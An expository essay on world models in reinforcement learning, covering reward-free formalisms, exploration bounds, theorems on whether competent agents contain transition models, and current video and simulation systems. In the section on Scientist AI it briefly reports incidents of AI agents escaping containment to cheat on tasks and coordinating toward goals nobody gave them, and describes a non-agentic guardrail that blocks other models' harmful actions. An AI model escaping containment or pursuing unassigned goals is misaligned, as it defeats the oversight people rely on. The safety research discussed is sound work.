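If no reward captures everything that matters, one can leave reward out and model only how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a controlled Markov process, defined there as an MDP without a reward function or a discount factor. Zhu keeps the reward but similarly separates it from the dynamics, so that the transition function depends on the environment and the reward depends on the task. For example, a kitchen follows the same physical rules whether a robot is there to cook or to clean.

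Removing the rewards also removes the discount factor γ, because there are no rewards left to weight. But if γ represents a real chance that the run will end, for example because the office may close for good on any day, that chance is a fact about the world and belongs in T as a transition to a final state.

For a POMDP, the removal has these effects:

| Part of the formalism | Without reward | Reason |
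|---|---|---|
| States and actions | kept | They describe the world and what the agent can do |
| Transition function T | kept | The battery drains as before |
| Observation function O | kept | The charge meter is still right 80% of the time |
| Belief update | kept | Its formula contains only T, O and the old belief |
| Optimal policy | lost | No policy is better than any other |
| Value of information | lost | It is a difference between two expected rewards |
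| Test of relevance | lost | Bisimulation puts all states in one group |

In the tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Two sounds from the left raise its belief that the tiger is there to 97%, with or without rewards. But without rewards, the agent has no basis for deciding whether 97% is high enough to stop listening.

When the agent should stop listening and open a door depends on the penalty for meeting the tiger, even if the tiger and the agent's hearing stay the same. With a prize of 10 and a listening penalty of 1, an agent on its last step should open a door even if it has heard nothing, provided the tiger's penalty is 10. If the tiger's penalty is 100, the agent should open a door only if it has heard the tiger at least two more times on one side than on the other. The required lead is three sounds for a penalty of 1,000 and four for a penalty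 of 10,000.

Removing the rewards also removes the value of a sound. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) defines the value of an observation as the expected reward of the best decision with it, minus that of the best decision without it. An agent that has to open a door can expect a reward of −45 without listening and −6.5 after one sound, so the first sound is worth 38.5, far more than the 1 point lost by listening. Without rewards, one can still calculate that the sound removes 0.39 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty, but not whether that reduction makes listening worthwhile.

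### Explicit goals

The simplest replacement for reward is a goal. Richens and colleagues write goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The formula ◇[S = s] means that the world eventually reaches state s, and ○[S = s] means that it does so at the next step. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. If τ is the run of states and actions that results, the best policy for a goal ψ is the one most likely to satisfy it:

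$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\Pr(\tau\models\psi\mid\pi,s_0)$$

This restores a ranking of policies without assigning a numerical value to a repaired machine. It also restores a test of relevance, because a difference matters if it changes the chance of success. The lamp can be ignored as long as no goal depends on it.

A goal is either satisfied or not, so it doesn't express how much delay or risk is acceptable. Suppose the tiger agent's goal is to find the prize eventually. It has no reason to listen, because it will eventually succeed by opening doors at random, however many tigers it meets. Now suppose the goal is to find the prize without ever meeting the tiger. If the agent listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, it succeeds 97.0% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three raises this to 99.5%, and a larger lead is always better, so no policy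 is best. A deadline would fix this, but somebody has to choose the deadline, much as somebody had to choose the rewards.

Richens and colleagues use such goals to prove theorems about what a competent agent must contain, for worlds whose state the agent can see.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Another approach postpones the reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out a protocol with two phases. In the first, the agent explores and records what happens but receives no rewards. In the second, the agent receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a nearly optimal policy for it using only the recorded data.

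This is useful when data are expensive and the questions are chosen after the data are collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who wants to check a system against several safety criteria after data collection has ended. Another example is a clinical trial whose data researchers later analyze for outcomes they hadn't specified at the start.

The main theoretical question is how much exploration this takes. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best return is roughly

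$$\frac{H^3\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Earlier algorithms need no more exploration than this, apart from logarithmic factors. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that no algorithm can do substantially better if the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. If the reward is known to come from a list of limited length, the |S|² factor falls to |S| when ε is small. In a world with 1,000 states, leaving the reward completely open therefore multiplies the required exploration by about 1,000.

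The extra factor arises for the same reason as the result on value equivalence. Data that must work for any possible reward have to give the right probability for every next state, whereas data for one known reward only have to give the right average value of the next state.

The lamp now increases the bound, because a later reward might depend on it. One lamp doubles the number of states and quadruples the bound. Ten independent lamps multiply the number of states by 1,024 and the bound by about a million, unless the algorithm can exploit their independence.

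The exploration phase also needs something to aim for. An ideal exploration policy, in the analysis by Ridel and Cohen, maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a,h}\log\mu_h(s,a)$$

where μ_h(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The logarithm makes it very costly to neglect any combination. The agent can't solve this directly, because it doesn't know T yet, so their algorithm gives it a series of artificial rewards that lead it around the whole world. Exploration without a task reward thus still uses rewards, which the algorithm makes up for itself.

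### Prediction error alone

Many systems simply train a model to predict what comes next, with no reward at any stage. The standard loss for a transition model, averaged over the states and actions in the data, is

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(s,a,\cdot)\,\big\|\,\hat T(s,a,\cdot)\big)\Big]$$

where KL again measures how badly the prediction fits the truth. This loss counts errors by their effect on probabilities, whatever their consequences. Suppose one model of the office predicts that a high battery survives a search with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, and is right about the lamp. Another is right about the battery but predicts that the lamp is on 70% of the time. For a search on a high battery, the first model's loss is 0.026 and the second's is 0.087. The loss therefore favors the model that is wrong about the battery, although only that error can affect the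 robot's decisions.

Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. It would disappear with unlimited data and a large enough network, because the true T has a loss of zero, but it can be serious when capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the network cannot represent the true model, training on this loss may miss a model that gives exactly the right values.

The usual defense is that a good model compresses what it sees and so drops what is unimportant. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes this view and counts changes of illumination among the irrelevant details a world model should discard. But it also lists how light and shadow change over time as part of the valuable physical knowledge in internet video. Both claims are reasonable, since a shadow may be a distraction to a robot that sorts cans and a warning to one that crosses a road, but compression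 alone doesn't determine which claim applies.

Prediction error is also a poor guide to action. If the tiger agent chose actions to keep its surprise low, it would never open a door. Once it is almost certain where the tiger is, the next sound has an average surprise of 0.61 bits. Opening a door would start a new game, in which the first sound is equally likely to come from either door and so has a surprise of 1 bit.

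### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, does away with reward as a separate ingredient. An agent has a POMDP without rewards and a probability distribution P̃ over observations (or states), in which the outcomes it prefers have high probability. It then chooses the actions a with the lowest expected free energy, which Wei writes as

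$$G(a)=-\mathbb E\big[\log\tilde P(o)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\big]$$

Q stands for the agent's own predictions. The first term favors actions that lead to preferred observations. The second favors actions whose observations will change the agent's beliefs a lot, so the agent has a reason to gather information for its own sake. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes a version that also has a novelty term, which rewards learning about T and O themselves.

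Reward may still be present. Researchers often set P̃(o) proportional to exp(λR(o)), where R is an ordinary reward and λ is a positive number. Then log P̃(o) is λR(o) plus a constant, and the first term is the expected reward on a different scale. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that somebody generally has to specify the preferences in advance, since these agents don't usually learn them.

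Torresan and colleagues also found that agents' preferences affected both their behavior and the model they learned. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from corner to corner. All ten agents with a definite target square for every step succeeded in every episode from the eighth to the 200th and last. Agents with only a final goal failed more often, but they eventually found all six shortest routes and learned more about the grid's transition function.

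The number λ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two sounds from the left can expect 6.7 points from opening the right-hand door. A third sound would give it about 0.035 nats of information (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms). This is worth only 0.035 points at λ = 1 but 35 points at λ = 0.001, so at the lower value an agent that looks only one step ahead will listen again. Wei warns that information can distract an agent in this way if its preferences are too weak.

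A POMDP planner with rewards doesn't need the second term, because it already chooses to listen when listening raises its expected reward. Wei shows that the term can partly compensate for a weakness of the basic form of active inference, which plans as if the agent will never update its beliefs on future observations. The proof assumes, among other things, that every observation provides at least 2 nats of information. Learning the tiger's location provides only 0.69 nats in total, so the proof doesn't cover even this small problem.

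### Models of the world without ends

The most ambitious proposal is to build a powerful AI that models the world and has no goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls this Scientist AI. In the version that he and several colleagues published in 2025, the system generates theories that might explain the data, and answers questions by averaging over them:

$$\Pr(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\text{data})=\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\theta)\,\Pr(\theta\mid\text{data})$$

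Here θ is a theory. Training still scores the system's answers, but for accuracy and not for bringing about any event in the world. In the tiger problem, such a system would report a 97% chance that the tiger is on the left and would not open either door.

Bengio's motive is safety. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, discusses incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and worked together toward goals that nobody had given them. A system that pursues no ends should have no reason to do this. It could also serve as a guardrail, by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if

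$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{action},\text{history})>\delta$$

With δ at 5%, the guardrail would stop the tiger agent from opening a door after one sound, when the risk is 15%, and allow it after two matching sounds, when the risk is 3%.

The project is at an early stage. Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July on LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor, judge and block other models. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the honest AI.

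One objection is that it takes little work to turn an accurate predictor into an agent. A user can have it predict the result of each available action, take the action with the most desirable result, and repeat. Planners use any transition model this way, so keeping the system free of goals requires controlling who can use it and for what.

Second, the guardrail needs a definition of harm and a value for δ, which partly replace reward. They require fewer choices than a full reward function, since the guardrail only has to identify what to forbid. But the guardrail has no way to determine in advance which details will matter. If its model merges "lamp on" and "lamp off" into one state, the guardrail will assign the same probability to an accident in the hall whether or not somebody is on the ladder.

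## Whether a competent agent must contain a transition model

An accurate transition model makes it easy to build an agent, but it is less clear whether every good agent contains one. Model-free methods train agents without a transition model, and in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can use the world as its own best model.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well on enough different goals, an outsider can reconstruct the transition function T from the agent's choices alone. They point out that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited for a similar claim, shows only that the best controller follows a deterministic policy under strong assumptions. By that standard, even a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model.

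### What the theorem assumes

The world is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition function T stays the same over time, every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of actions, and the agent sees the state. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

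The agent must also be competent. For every goal ψ of depth n or less,

$$\Pr(\psi\mid\text{agent})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi\Pr(\psi\mid\pi)$$

where δ is the shortfall. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how somebody trained it.

### Either-or goals

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the can-collecting robot's battery survives a search on a low charge. The true probability is 0.6. The robot starts with a high battery, and the outsider offers it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

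- search first, and then have the battery survive at most k of the next ten searches on a low charge;
- wait first, and then have the battery survive more than k of them.

The first action commits the robot to one of the two. There is no deadline, so the robot can always run its battery down again for another try, and nothing it does changes the odds of each try. The chances of success therefore depend only on k and 0.6.

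| k | Survives at most k times | Survives more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 83% | wait |
| 5 | 37% | 63% | wait |
| 6 | 62% | 38% | search |
| 7 | 83% | 17% | search |

The best policy switches from waiting to searching at k = 6, so the outsider estimates the probability as 6/10. The estimate is usually approximate, since any true probability between about 0.55 and 0.65 would produce the same switch, but more tries narrow this range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives an estimate of all of T. The outsider only has to ask for the robot's first action each time, without watching it carry out a goal.

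### The error bound

A robot with a shortfall may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are about equally likely to succeed. If it switches at k*, the chances of at most k* survivals and of at least k* survivals must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or 47% for δ = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a result far from the average, then limits how far k* can be from the average number of survivals.

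Each try uses two sub-goals, the search and its result, and the first action uses one more. A goal of depth n therefore allows (n − 1)/2 tries, and the error is at most

$$\big|\hat T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(s,a,s')\,\big(1-T(s,a,s')\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a shortfall of 10%, the bound is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075. The bound is loose here. With 50 tries, such an agent must switch at exactly k = 25, and that switch point is compatible only with true probabilities within about 0.015 of 0.5.

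Greater depth can make up for a larger shortfall. If an agent falls short by 90% at depths up to 901, the error bound is still 0.075. Rare events are harder to recover. With a 10% shortfall at depth 101, the bound for a transition with probability 0.01 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard of competence and still treat a rare accident as impossible.

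### Agents that look one step ahead

If all of an agent's goals must come true on the next step, its choices put no limit on any transition probability, even if it is optimal. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose the robot's battery is high, its goal is for the battery to be low on the next step, and it chooses to search rather than wait. This shows only that searching is at least as likely as waiting to leave the battery low. The two probabilities could be 0.2 and 0, as they are in the office, or 0.9 and 0.9.

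### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. Even so, with goals of depth up to 600, the recovered probabilities had an average error of only 0.031 for the most experienced agents and 0.155 for the least experienced. Limiting the depth to 10 raised the error for the least experienced agents only to 0.171, so most of their error probably came from what they had learned rather than from the extraction.

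These agents planned with their own transition models, which were hidden from the extraction procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can find a model when the agent has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model ends up with one.

### Agents that choose at random

The theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this restriction but requires a shortfall below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options never falls short by more than half, and its choices reveal nothing. With m tries, the new bound is

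$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)\,L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

where T is short for T(s, a, s′). In the case worked out above, this raises the bound from 0.075 to 0.12. The outsider also needs to know the probability of each first action, not just a single choice.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. "At most 25 of 50" covers about 600 trillion orders of success and failure, and an agent must understand all of them as one goal. Each simpler goal allows only two sequences, such as ten survivals or s rescues in a row. Ten survivals have a probability of 0.6%, compared with 1.0% for five rescues and 0.4% for six. The best policy therefore switches from rescues to survivals between s = 5 and s = 6, which again gives an estimate of about 0.60. If the shortfall is below one half, the error shrinks roughly as (log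 n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes proves that the result for randomizing agents also holds under partial observability, even if all states look the same. Suppose the robot's charge meter always shows "high", but its goals refer to the true charge. Because there is no deadline, the robot can act at random until it has made ten searches on a low battery, even though it never knows which searches those were. It succeeds as often as a robot that can see its charge. Only the first action requires knowledge, and the 0.6 can still be inferred from that action.

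The robot could not have learned this number from its meter. Someone who could see the battery must have either told the robot when it succeeded or built the number in.

The result changes if the goals refer to observations instead of hidden states. If the meter always shows "high", every policy is equally good at every goal about the meter's reading, so an outsider can learn nothing about the transitions from good behavior. Cifuentes does not determine which transitions an outsider can recover in less extreme cases, and notes that penalizing delay could also make the result fail, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

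*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers goals about observations, where the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce a given result. Yes-or-no bets are not enough to recover the probability of that result, because an agent should bet "yes" whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two POMDPs in which all the best bets are the same but the probabilities differ. To estimate the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten evenly spaced tickets and no shortfall, the typical error is at most 0.05.

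This recovers predictions about observations, as in a predictive state representation, but not necessarily a transition function over hidden states, because observations alone may not determine that function.

Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory. In the four-square corridor, the chance of reaching the goal by moving west rises from 33% at the start to 68% after two moves east onto blank squares. The agent sees a blank square both times but should bet "no" the first time and "yes" the second. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two situations, a fixed bet loses about half of the achievable success in one of them.

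*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for an agent that sees the state but not which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them there. This doesn't mean that the memory contains the transition probabilities. To recover those, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the values of a set of one-step test goals. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because those values are predictions about the next state.

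### Narrow and imperfect agents

Most reinforcement learning agents learn to maximize a single reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for one reward reveals about the world. For someone who starts out considering all transition functions equally likely, the answer is exactly

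$$|S|\,\log_2|A|\ \text{bits}$$

for any reward that is not the same in every state. In a world with four states and two actions, there are 16 deterministic policies, and each is the best one in an equal share of possible worlds. Learning which one is best therefore gives 4 bits. T in such a world consists of 24 independent real numbers, so 4 bits is very little. Harwood and colleagues consider the either-or goals unnatural, and their result shows how much the theorem depends on having a wide range of goals.

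Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is not optimal and reacts only to the current state and goal, no limit below 100% on its shortfall from the best policy can hold for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete a step, and a goal repeats that step 1,000 times, the agent will succeed only 0.004% as often. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it undermines the idea that one can always get a more accurate model from an imperfect agent by giving it deeper goals.

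One response is to average the shortfall over the test goals, as Nayebi does. This fits the experiments better, since those agents failed completely on some goals but did well on average. However, the resulting bound includes a term proportional to the average shortfall, which doesn't vanish as the goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Their test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so researchers can use it to check an agent's knowledge but not to discover facts about an unknown world.

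### What "contains" means

The paper by Richens and colleagues is titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings and *General agents contain world models* in another version. Strictly speaking, the theorem shows that the agent's policy determines T to within a certain error. They say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

Suppose the robot has only a table that lists the right first action for every either-or goal. An outsider could recover the 0.6 from this table, although nothing in the robot predicts what the battery will do. Many people would hesitate to call the table a world model. But the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth, so a table covering them all would soon be too large to store. A network of realistic size that handles all these goals probably relies on something they have in common, and the transition probabilities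 are the obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

To find out what an agent contains, researchers have to examine its internals, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they read and edited a taxi's location in a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues note that if researchers train a second program to read the activity, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in that program. Extracting a model from the agent's choices avoids this problem, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has and uses badly. If an agent plans well with a false model, this method recovers the false model, which may be what a safety auditor wants to see.

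Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. If "model" means information about T, this follows for agents that meet the theorem's standard. It doesn't follow that designers must build in a separate transition model, because a model-free method might produce the same information as a by-product.

The recovered model also covers only what the agent's goals involve. If all of the robot's goals concern its battery, an observer can't infer anything about the office lamp from its choices. Richens and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming the agent is competent at goals about every state, including states of the lamp, which is why the recovered model includes the lamp.

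Even a perfectly recovered T doesn't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent in the corridor tries to move east and slips west. If a wet patch on the floor reverses every move, the agent would have slipped east had it tried to move west, but if each action has its own independent chance of slipping, it probably would not have. T is the same in both cases, and Nayebi proves that even optimal behavior on all the test goals doesn't generally settle such questions.

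## Systems now called world models, compared with the definition

In June 2026, World Labs, a company cofounded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published an essay that sorts the systems now called world models by what they output. The essay starts from the POMDP loop but omits the reward, leaving a controlled Markov process with observations.

The essay defines a state as a complete description of every object and property in the world at one moment. The formalism requires only that a state determine the probabilities of whatever the model is meant to predict, so a model of snakes and ladders can leave out what the counters are made of.

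### Renderers, simulators and planners

In World Labs' terms, a renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to look at, and their visual quality matters most. Ordinary video generators and Genie 3 are renderers. A simulator outputs states, which people and programs can measure and compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. For the can-collecting robot, a renderer would draw the charge meter as it will look after a search, a simulator would output the charge itself, and a planner would output the action "recharge".

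World Labs considers simulators the most important of these, because a scene's geometry and physics determine both how it looks and what an action does in it. A model that accurately represents how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup from any angle, predict what a push would do to it, and guide a hand to pick it up.

World Labs has a commercial interest in this ranking. Its product Marble, which generates 3D scenes from text, images or video, is the essay's example of a first step toward simulation. The company's *Research & Insights* page also lists a public programming interface for Marble and a newer model, Atlas. In September, World Labs agreed to join the chip maker AMD, in a deal expected to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026). *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion. This doesn't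 make the sorting wrong, but it is a reason for some caution about the claim that simulation matters most.

### Which of them predict a next state

A planner is a policy. The rule "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" outputs the right action in every state but predicts nothing, so it isn't a world model in the narrow sense. Richens and colleagues showed that a sufficiently competent agent's choices determine the transition function to within some error, but only if the agent can pursue a wide range of goals. World Labs's planner category includes two kinds of system whose outputs look the same: model-based systems, which consult a transition model before they act, and robot policies, which may go straight from camera images to movements.

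Simulators come closest to the narrow definition, though not all of them meet it. The essay requires a representation that is "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful", so a system that represents only geometry can qualify. Marble outputs a viewable scene and collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine uses to detect contact. These describe the scene at one moment. The physics engine has to supply the transitions, and for that it also needs masses and friction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, likewise warns against confusing Marble's collision geometry with a learned model of dynamics. Marble's output is more like a "world model" in STRIPS, which was a description of a single situation.

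The Shanghai team identifies renderers with the observation function O, which takes a state as its input. That fits a program that draws a picture from a 3D description, but not Genie 3, which receives no state, only the frames so far and the player's latest action. To get the next frame right, Genie 3 has to approximate the probability of each observation given the history and the action, which depends on the transition function and the belief as well as on O. So an interactive renderer is a next-state predictor if the history counts as the state.

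Still, a renderer may never compute anything like a physical state. If the robot's charge meter always shows "high", a renderer that always draws "high" is perfect but contains no information about the battery. A game in which the player can leave a room and come back is more demanding, because the correct frames on return depend on what was in the room.

A text-to-video generator fits the definition less closely. It receives a description at the start but no actions afterward, so it predicts what usually follows such a description. A prompt can mention an action, such as a hand pushing a cup, but the user can't change the action partway through the clip.

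### Rival definitions

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, published by the Shanghai team in July 2026, objects that the taxonomy classifies ways of reading out an internal model but doesn't define the model itself. The same network might produce pixels, positions or actions, depending on the query. The paper's best example is NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which acts as a renderer when it generates video, a simulator when it predicts the result of an action, and a planner when it outputs actions.

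World Labs would probably accept much of this, since the essay calls the categories projections of one underlying understanding, but the objection is still sound. In the Manhattan taxi experiment, nearly all of every network's top predictions were legal turns, but the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from even the best network's routes contained impossible streets. The legal turns therefore didn't show that the networks had a coherent map of the city. On the other hand, a system's outputs are much easier to check than what its network represents inside.

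The Shanghai team defines a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world", built with limited computing power. This definition still centers on the transition function. The word "physical" would exclude MuZero's model of chess, but the team explains that it uses "world model" as shorthand for a physical world model. The team also holds that a system should first understand what is happening and why, and that predictions serve mainly to test and refine that understanding. In POMDP terms, this gives more weight to the belief about the present state than most definitions do.

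The definition doesn't mention actions, although the team wants models to predict the effects of interventions where these are relevant. That qualification allows for models like GraphCast, which forecasts the weather by taking hundreds of atmospheric variables, predicting their next values, and repeating. Nobody controls the weather, so GraphCast doesn't take actions as input. The team counts it as a scientific simulator but not as an agentic world model.

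*Critiques of World Models* (2025), by Eric Xing, Mingkai Deng, Jinyu Hou and Zhiting Hu, stays closer to the narrow definition. In their view, the purpose of a world model is to let an agent imagine the consequences of alternative actions and pick the best one, so a model that generates convincing videos but can't support such comparisons doesn't serve that purpose. *PAN* (2025) describes a system built on these ideas. It separates the world model, which approximates the environment, from an "agent model", which chooses actions. This separation contradicts the view that planners count as world models.

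*World Reasoning Arena* (2026) draws on the same critique and writes the definition as $s'\sim p(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the transition function in other notation. The definition does not limit the world to physics, and one of the paper's examples is a person who wonders whether helping someone in distress will lead to gratitude, exhaustion or no change. A classification by output covers little of the development of world models as Xing and co-authors describe it. According to *Business World Model* (2026), which applies the idea to companies, they use five headings: data, representation, architecture, objective and usage.

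Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, start from the standard transition, observation and reward models, but argue that many systems fit these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. Their own definition requires internal representations built from perception, simulation that depends on actions, and long-term memory. They exclude text-to-video generation because it lacks rich perceptual input, even though some of them work on Kling, a commercial video generator. They also exclude code generation and web search because these usually don't involve images or the physical world.

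The definition in *OpenWorldLib* and the narrow one each cover systems that the other may not. The model in Dyna recorded which moves lead where in a maze. It is a clear example of a transition model, but it had little or no perception, so it would have trouble qualifying under *OpenWorldLib*. Zeng and colleagues also count work on robot policies that predict actions directly from images as world-model research, though these policies need not predict any state.

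The 2026 survey *World Models*, which shares its main title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, notes that in model-based reinforcement learning the term often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. The survey itself uses a broader definition, in which the model takes a state and an action and predicts the next observation, the next state and the reward. When the agent can't see the state, the model has to infer it from the history. The survey requires that predictions depend on the agent's actions and support decisions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* similarly treats the influence of actions on outcomes as part of what a world model describes. Dependence on actions is the most common point of agreement among these definitions, and it rules out a video generator that takes only a prompt.

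### Six systems side by side

| System | Inputs | Outputs | Where the state is | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video generator, such as Sora | A description, sometimes a first image | A video | Nowhere explicit; perhaps in the network's internal activity | None |
| Interactive video model, such as Genie 3 | Frames so far and the user's latest action | The next frame | In the past frames and the internal activity | None |
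| Physics engine | Positions, velocities, material properties and applied forces | The same quantities one moment later | In an explicit list of numbers | None, unless someone adds a task |
| Latent-state agent, such as DreamerV3 | Images, past actions and, in training, rewards | Next latent state, image and reward, as well as actions | In a learned vector | Predicted by the model and used to train the policy |
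| Robot policy | Camera images and an instruction | Movements | No separate state required | Not an input or output, though some training methods use it |
| Language model of a text environment | The task, recent text and an action | The text that the environment will print next | In the prompt, approximately; the environment's own state is hidden | Sometimes predicted along with the text |

The physics engine matches the narrow definition best, although it is hand-written rather than learned. One part of DreamerV3 is a transition model. The interactive video model and the language model qualify if we accept a history as the state.

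*WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a function from the present state, an action and a plan to the next state. The paper's system has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 2 million recorded robot runs. In its main use, it takes an image and a written instruction and generates a video of the task. A second network then compares successive frames and infers which arm movements would produce the changes between them. The whole system therefore outputs the action, which the definition treats as an input. The paper also describes a version that generates video from given actions, which is closer to the definition.

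The same paper has a smaller gap. In its latent-space version of the definition, an encoder computes each latent state from one observation. Such a state generally lacks the Markov property. For example, a single image of a rolling ball doesn't show the ball's velocity.

### Whether video generators obey physics

A renderer could still be useful as a simulator if its videos followed physical laws closely enough for someone to read the states from them. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) notes that recent video models are markedly better than those in the original study of Physics-IQ, a widely used physics test. Their current performance is hard to put in a single number. In *Phantom*'s (2026) comparison, the open model Wan2.2-TI2V-5B scores 25.2 for physical common sense on the benchmark VideoPhy and 69.2 on its successor, VideoPhy-2. Chi and colleagues report 80% for physical law on their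 own benchmark, but also describe "physical hallucinations" in their model's videos.

Scores like these mostly measure whether a video looks plausible. A transition model's predictions must also change correctly when the conditions change. In November 2026, *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) tested this on ten models that generate a video from a first image and a text prompt. The scenes show everyday objects sliding, falling and knocking into each other. The prompts state the gravity, friction or starting speed, and a physics engine provides the correct result.

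To estimate the gravity in a generated video, they track the objects and replay the scene in the physics engine with many values of gravity. The value whose replay best matches the video is its effective gravity. This works only if they hold friction fixed. A book sliding across a table slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, so doubling the friction and halving the gravity would leave its motion unchanged. Observing the motion alone doesn't determine which combination is right, as with the hidden states behind a screen of random digits.

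When Li and colleagues ran videos from the physics engine through this procedure, it recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%, friction with 1.4% and speed with 1.1%. Even the lowest errors for generated videos were more than ten times as large. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest errors for gravity and friction. Asked for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², it produced a video that matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than gravity on Earth. An object dropped from one meter takes about 1.1 seconds to land on the Moon, but would take 0.4 seconds at 11.8 m/s².

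Across the ten models, the correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for the physics engine's own videos.

A second test uses pairs of conditions with opposite results. In one pair, a book slides into a can and tips it onto a shelf at the higher speed but not at the lower speed. A model that always shows the same result gets one video of each pair right, so it scores 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs. A model that picks each result at random gets 25% of pairs right. Although some prompts stated the expected result, the best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, got 31% or 42% of pairs right, depending on the style of the prompt. MiniMax-H3 was the most accurate on single videos close to the tipping point, at 67% and 70%, but got only 23% and 19% of pairs right.

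Common measures of visual similarity do not reveal these failures. Li and colleagues found that a video that just repeats the first frame scores better than all ten models on these measures, presumably because most of a scene stays still and the measures penalize a wrong movement more than no movement.

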